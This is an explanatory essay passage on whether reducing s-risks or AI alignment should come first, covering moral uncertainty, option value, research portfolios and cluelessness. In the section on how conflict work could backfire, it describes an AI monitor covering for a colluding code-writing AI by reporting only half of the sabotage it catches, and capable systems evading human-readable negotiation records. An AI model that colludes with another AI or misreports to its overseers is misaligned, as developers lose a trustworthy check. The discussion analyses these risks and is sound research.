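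The argument for treating suffering as equally bad on both views is that the views agree about every choice that involves only suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a third approach, which rescales the theories so that the value of outcomes varies by about the same amount on each. They compare the approaches on a choice between a safe option, which would probably lead to a pleasant but unambitious utopia, and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one. Depending on the approach, the gamble comes out far worse than extinction, slightly worse than the safe option, or much better than the safe option.

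They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have more influence when every option is better than extinction. Choices that involve large-scale threats being carried out often don't meet that condition.

The same problem affects the harm weight, *w*. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that *w* should be 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it should be 1,000. If they hold the value of goods fixed, the average is about 101, close to the point where alignment and threat prevention tied in the earlier comparison. If they hold the badness of harms fixed, the result is about 1.1, and alignment ranks well ahead. With the value of goods fixed, even a tiny chance that the worst suffering has absolute priority would outweigh everything else.

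In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. He suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. In the earlier comparison, alignment led by at least 9 to 1 when *w* was 10, so with his weights it would rank higher unless producing suffering also takes far fewer resources than producing happiness.

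### Robustness and option value

One way to avoid choosing a scale is to look for work that almost every moral view supports. People disagree about whether a good future needs happiness, achievement, beauty or freedom, but few deny that extreme suffering is bad, and even fewer would defend a destructive war. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that reducing s-risks could therefore be the best choice for someone who is morally uncertain, even if it isn't the top priority on the view they find most plausible.

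*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* applies a similar idea to whole portfolios. Its author prefers a set of projects that does better than doing nothing on every plausible worldview, and expects this to shift resources towards s-risks and nonhuman animals. The author considers this rule a personal preference, not a requirement of rationality.

People can agree that something is bad but disagree about how much it matters, which weakens this argument. Both views in the donor's example support both projects, so the test can't rank one project above the other. Alignment fails the test mainly for people who think the futures it saves would be bad, or who worry about near misses. Increasing the number of future people is much more controversial, so robustness is a stronger argument against that than against alignment.

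Moral uncertainty can also be a reason to put human survival first. If nobody knows what matters most, people could try to keep humanity alive and in control until it finds out. Suppose people today have a 30 per cent chance of identifying the right priorities, and later generations with centuries to think would have an 80 per cent chance. It would then be worth giving up some progress on today's favourite cause to make sure those generations get to choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes this option-value argument to MacAskill.

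The Center replies that humanity can lose this choice without going extinct. S-risks tend to occur in futures where ordinary human values no longer have control. AI systems might have permanently taken power, or people might have settled space before thinking carefully about what to do there, and then been too far apart to coordinate. In the example, if people can act on what they learn in only half of the futures where humanity survives, the chance of choosing well and acting on it falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The other half may contain most of the s-risks.

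This reply is stronger against pandemic prevention than against alignment, because alignment also aims to keep people in control. But the option-value argument also supports some work on conflict, because a war, or the fear of one, could push rival powers into permanent commitments before anyone has had time to reflect. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include space governance and explicitly temporary commitments, both of which might make this less likely. The argument gives less support to work on conflicts between misaligned systems, since humanity would probably have already lost its ability to choose.

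### Dividing the work between people who disagree

People with different values can waste resources by working against each other. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one group lobbies governments against space exploration because it wants to prevent suffering, while another lobbies for space exploration because it wants to build a great civilisation. If each spends $1 million and the campaigns cancel out, both groups would have done better to spend the money on something they both want, such as protections for the beings who will live in space.

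People with different priorities can also gain by exchanging jobs. Suppose a machine learning engineer cares most about preventing conflict, and a game theorist cares most about alignment. The engineer could do 10 units of work on alignment or 2 on conflict, while the game theorist could do 3 on alignment or 6 on conflict. If each works on their own priority, they do 3 units of alignment work and 2 of conflict work. If they exchange jobs, they do 10 units of alignment work and 6 of conflict work, which both prefer.

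The exchange works only if each side trusts the other to keep the agreement and neither thinks the other's work does harm. Formal agreements would be hard to enforce. Some suffering-focused longtermists instead propose a shared portfolio, in which the community funds work that reflects the range of its members' values and people choose jobs partly by what they are good at. They compare people who want a vast future population to parents who want many children. Such parents have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children ends up miserable.

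A portfolio can also offset the side effects of alignment work. Suppose each unit of alignment work adds 1 unit of s-risk and each unit of targeted work removes 5. The portfolio then reduces s-risk overall as long as more than a sixth of it is targeted work. Someone who mainly wants alignment could accept that, since it means giving up only a modest amount of alignment work, and a suffering-focused person would have less reason to oppose the rest of the portfolio. Nobody knows the real ratio, or even whether alignment work adds to s-risk.

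For most people, the portfolio argument has more effect on how many people should work on each problem than on which problem comes first. Since far fewer people work on conflict than on alignment, an uncertain person with a background in bargaining theory has good reason to work on conflict. Someone with unusual talent for interpreting neural networks may do more for both groups by working on alignment.

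Values still affect where people choose to work. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Summer Update 2025* that she decided to leave the Center on Long-Term Risk largely because of ethical differences, since she doesn't hold a suffering-focused view. She thought she would do more good working on other longtermist priorities at Forethought, but planned to keep looking for ways to help reduce s-risks.

### How work on conflict could backfire

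Helping AI systems cooperate might also help them collude against people. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of the main dangers of having many AI systems, alongside conflict. Suppose a developer has one AI write code and another check it for sabotage, and the checker catches 90 in every 100 attempts. If the two can make secret deals that they trust each other to keep, the checker might report only half of the attempts it catches, or 45 in every 100.

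The risk depends on what researchers improve. Better ways to make binding commitments, or to inspect another system's intentions, could help AI systems conspire as much as they help them avoid conflict. Reducing spite seems less dangerous, though a system that dislikes harming other AI systems might also be reluctant to report them. Developers could try to make cooperation visible, for example by requiring AI systems to negotiate in records that humans can read, but capable systems might find ways around this.

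People who mainly fear losing control have the most reason to worry about collusion. In the earlier comparison, cutting the chance of executed threats by 1 percentage point gained about 0.02 points at a *w* of 1, so the same work would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of losing control by more than about 0.02 percentage points. At a *w* of 100, that threshold is about 1 percentage point.

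Attempts to change how AI systems bargain could backfire in other ways:

- **Exploitation.** Suppose two evenly matched systems dispute 100 units, and developers train one of them to accept any offer rather than fight. A rival that learns this can offer 1 unit instead of 50. No war takes place, but if the peaceful system was the one with humane values, those values lose nearly everything. Success may also encourage the rival to make more threats.
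- **Higher demands.** As with safe Pareto improvements, making failure less harmful can lead systems to demand more. If a measure halved the harm from each failed negotiation but raised the failure rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the expected harm would rise by half.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers research on cooperation between AI systems a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment work. It thinks targeted measures are generally less likely to backfire than broad ones, because they change fewer things. But a targeted measure relies more on a particular account of how the danger arises, and that account may leave out something important.

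In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni separates two questions about whether a measure is robust. The first is whether a change in a given direction, such as making AI systems less spiteful, would be good. The second is whether the measure would bring about that change. For example, less spite might be good in nearly every scenario, but a training method meant to remove it might only teach the system to hide it.

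The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* introduced a research programme on such problems, called "strategic readiness", to work out when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risks. The planned methods included forecasting near-term AI progress, planning for different scenarios and modelling the effects of possible measures. Taylor wrote in mid-2025 that this work was needed because many intuitive approaches backfire. The team was building tools to help decide which measures would help and when to use them.

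Most of this research is not public, so outsiders can't judge how well the tools work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the research has mainly supported its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements, and has included studying when promoting such improvements might undermine them. For 2026, the Center planned to look for developments that would show when its measures were safe to use. This approach makes it reasonable to fund research now without yet asking AI companies to adopt the results, but the Center could miss its chance if it waits too long.

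### When nobody can tell whether the work helps

People may know too little about an action's long-run effects to say whether it does more good than harm. Mogensen (2019) argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that this problem threatens many of the priority rankings effective altruists have proposed.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, model such uncertainty with ranges of probabilities instead of single figures. In an example based on Mogensen's, a donor chooses between malaria nets, which do 10 units of good for a child, and granting a sick child's wish, which does 1. The donation may also affect whether future generations run out of resources. The outcome for those generations is worth −100 if they run out and 50 if they don't.

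If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of running out is 30 per cent, and the total expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor buys nets, population growth might raise that chance, but the evidence supports anything from 30 to 80 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from 15 down to −60. The nets could be better or much worse than the wish, so the donor is clueless about which choice is better overall.

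A conventional reply is to choose a best guess within the range and act on it, but Kollin and colleagues think any such guess would be arbitrary. They propose "bracketing", in which the donor sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the example, the donor ignores future generations, compares 10 with 1, and chooses the nets. In the version the paper favours, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom they can still say which option is better.

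This tends to favour near-term causes, since people usually know more about the immediate effects of their actions than about the distant ones. A high harm weight doesn't help, because if a project might lower the chance of executed threats by 0.1 percentage points or raise it by 0.05, a higher *w* increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

Kollin and colleagues aren't reassured by the idea that people need only steer the world into a good persistent state, because people could know which states are good without knowing how to reach them. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. There may also be important possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

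Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, although Kollin and colleagues describe a way to keep such cycles from leading someone to give up value for nothing. They also acknowledge that their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that seems clearly worth having. This limitation matters here because much of the work on s-risks, including strategic readiness, is an attempt to become less clueless.

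The simpler longtermist argument also depends on how people treat small probabilities. Tarsney (2020) modelled interventions whose effects become harder to predict further into the future. In this model, longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value, but on some assumptions it does well because of tiny chances of enormous benefits.

Clifton explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025)* that he was stepping down as executive director because he had become increasingly convinced that nobody could tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks would increase or decrease suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part of his time to making grants for animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the problem of cluelessness.

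His successors, Cook and Taylor, took the arguments seriously and agreed that the low probability of s-risks made it harder to find reliable measures, but they thought the Center should continue its mission. DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, has since written the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2027 plans for safe Pareto improvements. Accepting that the problem is serious doesn't seem to settle what a person should work on.

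The same doubts apply to putting alignment first. Alignment research could help companies build dangerous systems sooner, strengthen a cruel ruler or make a near miss more likely. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have argued that every estimate in any reasonable range would be above 0.001 lives saved for every $100 spent on reducing AI risk. Kollin and colleagues consider this far too confident.

Alignment has one advantage under bracketing, because an AI takeover could kill people who are alive today. Suppose malaria nets save a life for $5,000, so $1 million saves 200 lives. Among the 8 billion people alive now, $1 million spent on alignment would save as many on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying soon by one in 40 million. That threshold is low if people can tell that the work reduces the risk at all. If they can't, bracketing would lead them to set alignment aside too.

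Work to prevent a war between AI systems in the next few decades has the same advantage, since such a war could also kill people alive now, but research on threats between civilisations in the distant future doesn't. Someone who accepted bracketing might therefore still fund alignment and some near-term conflict prevention, while dropping the work that matters most to many suffering-focused longtermists.
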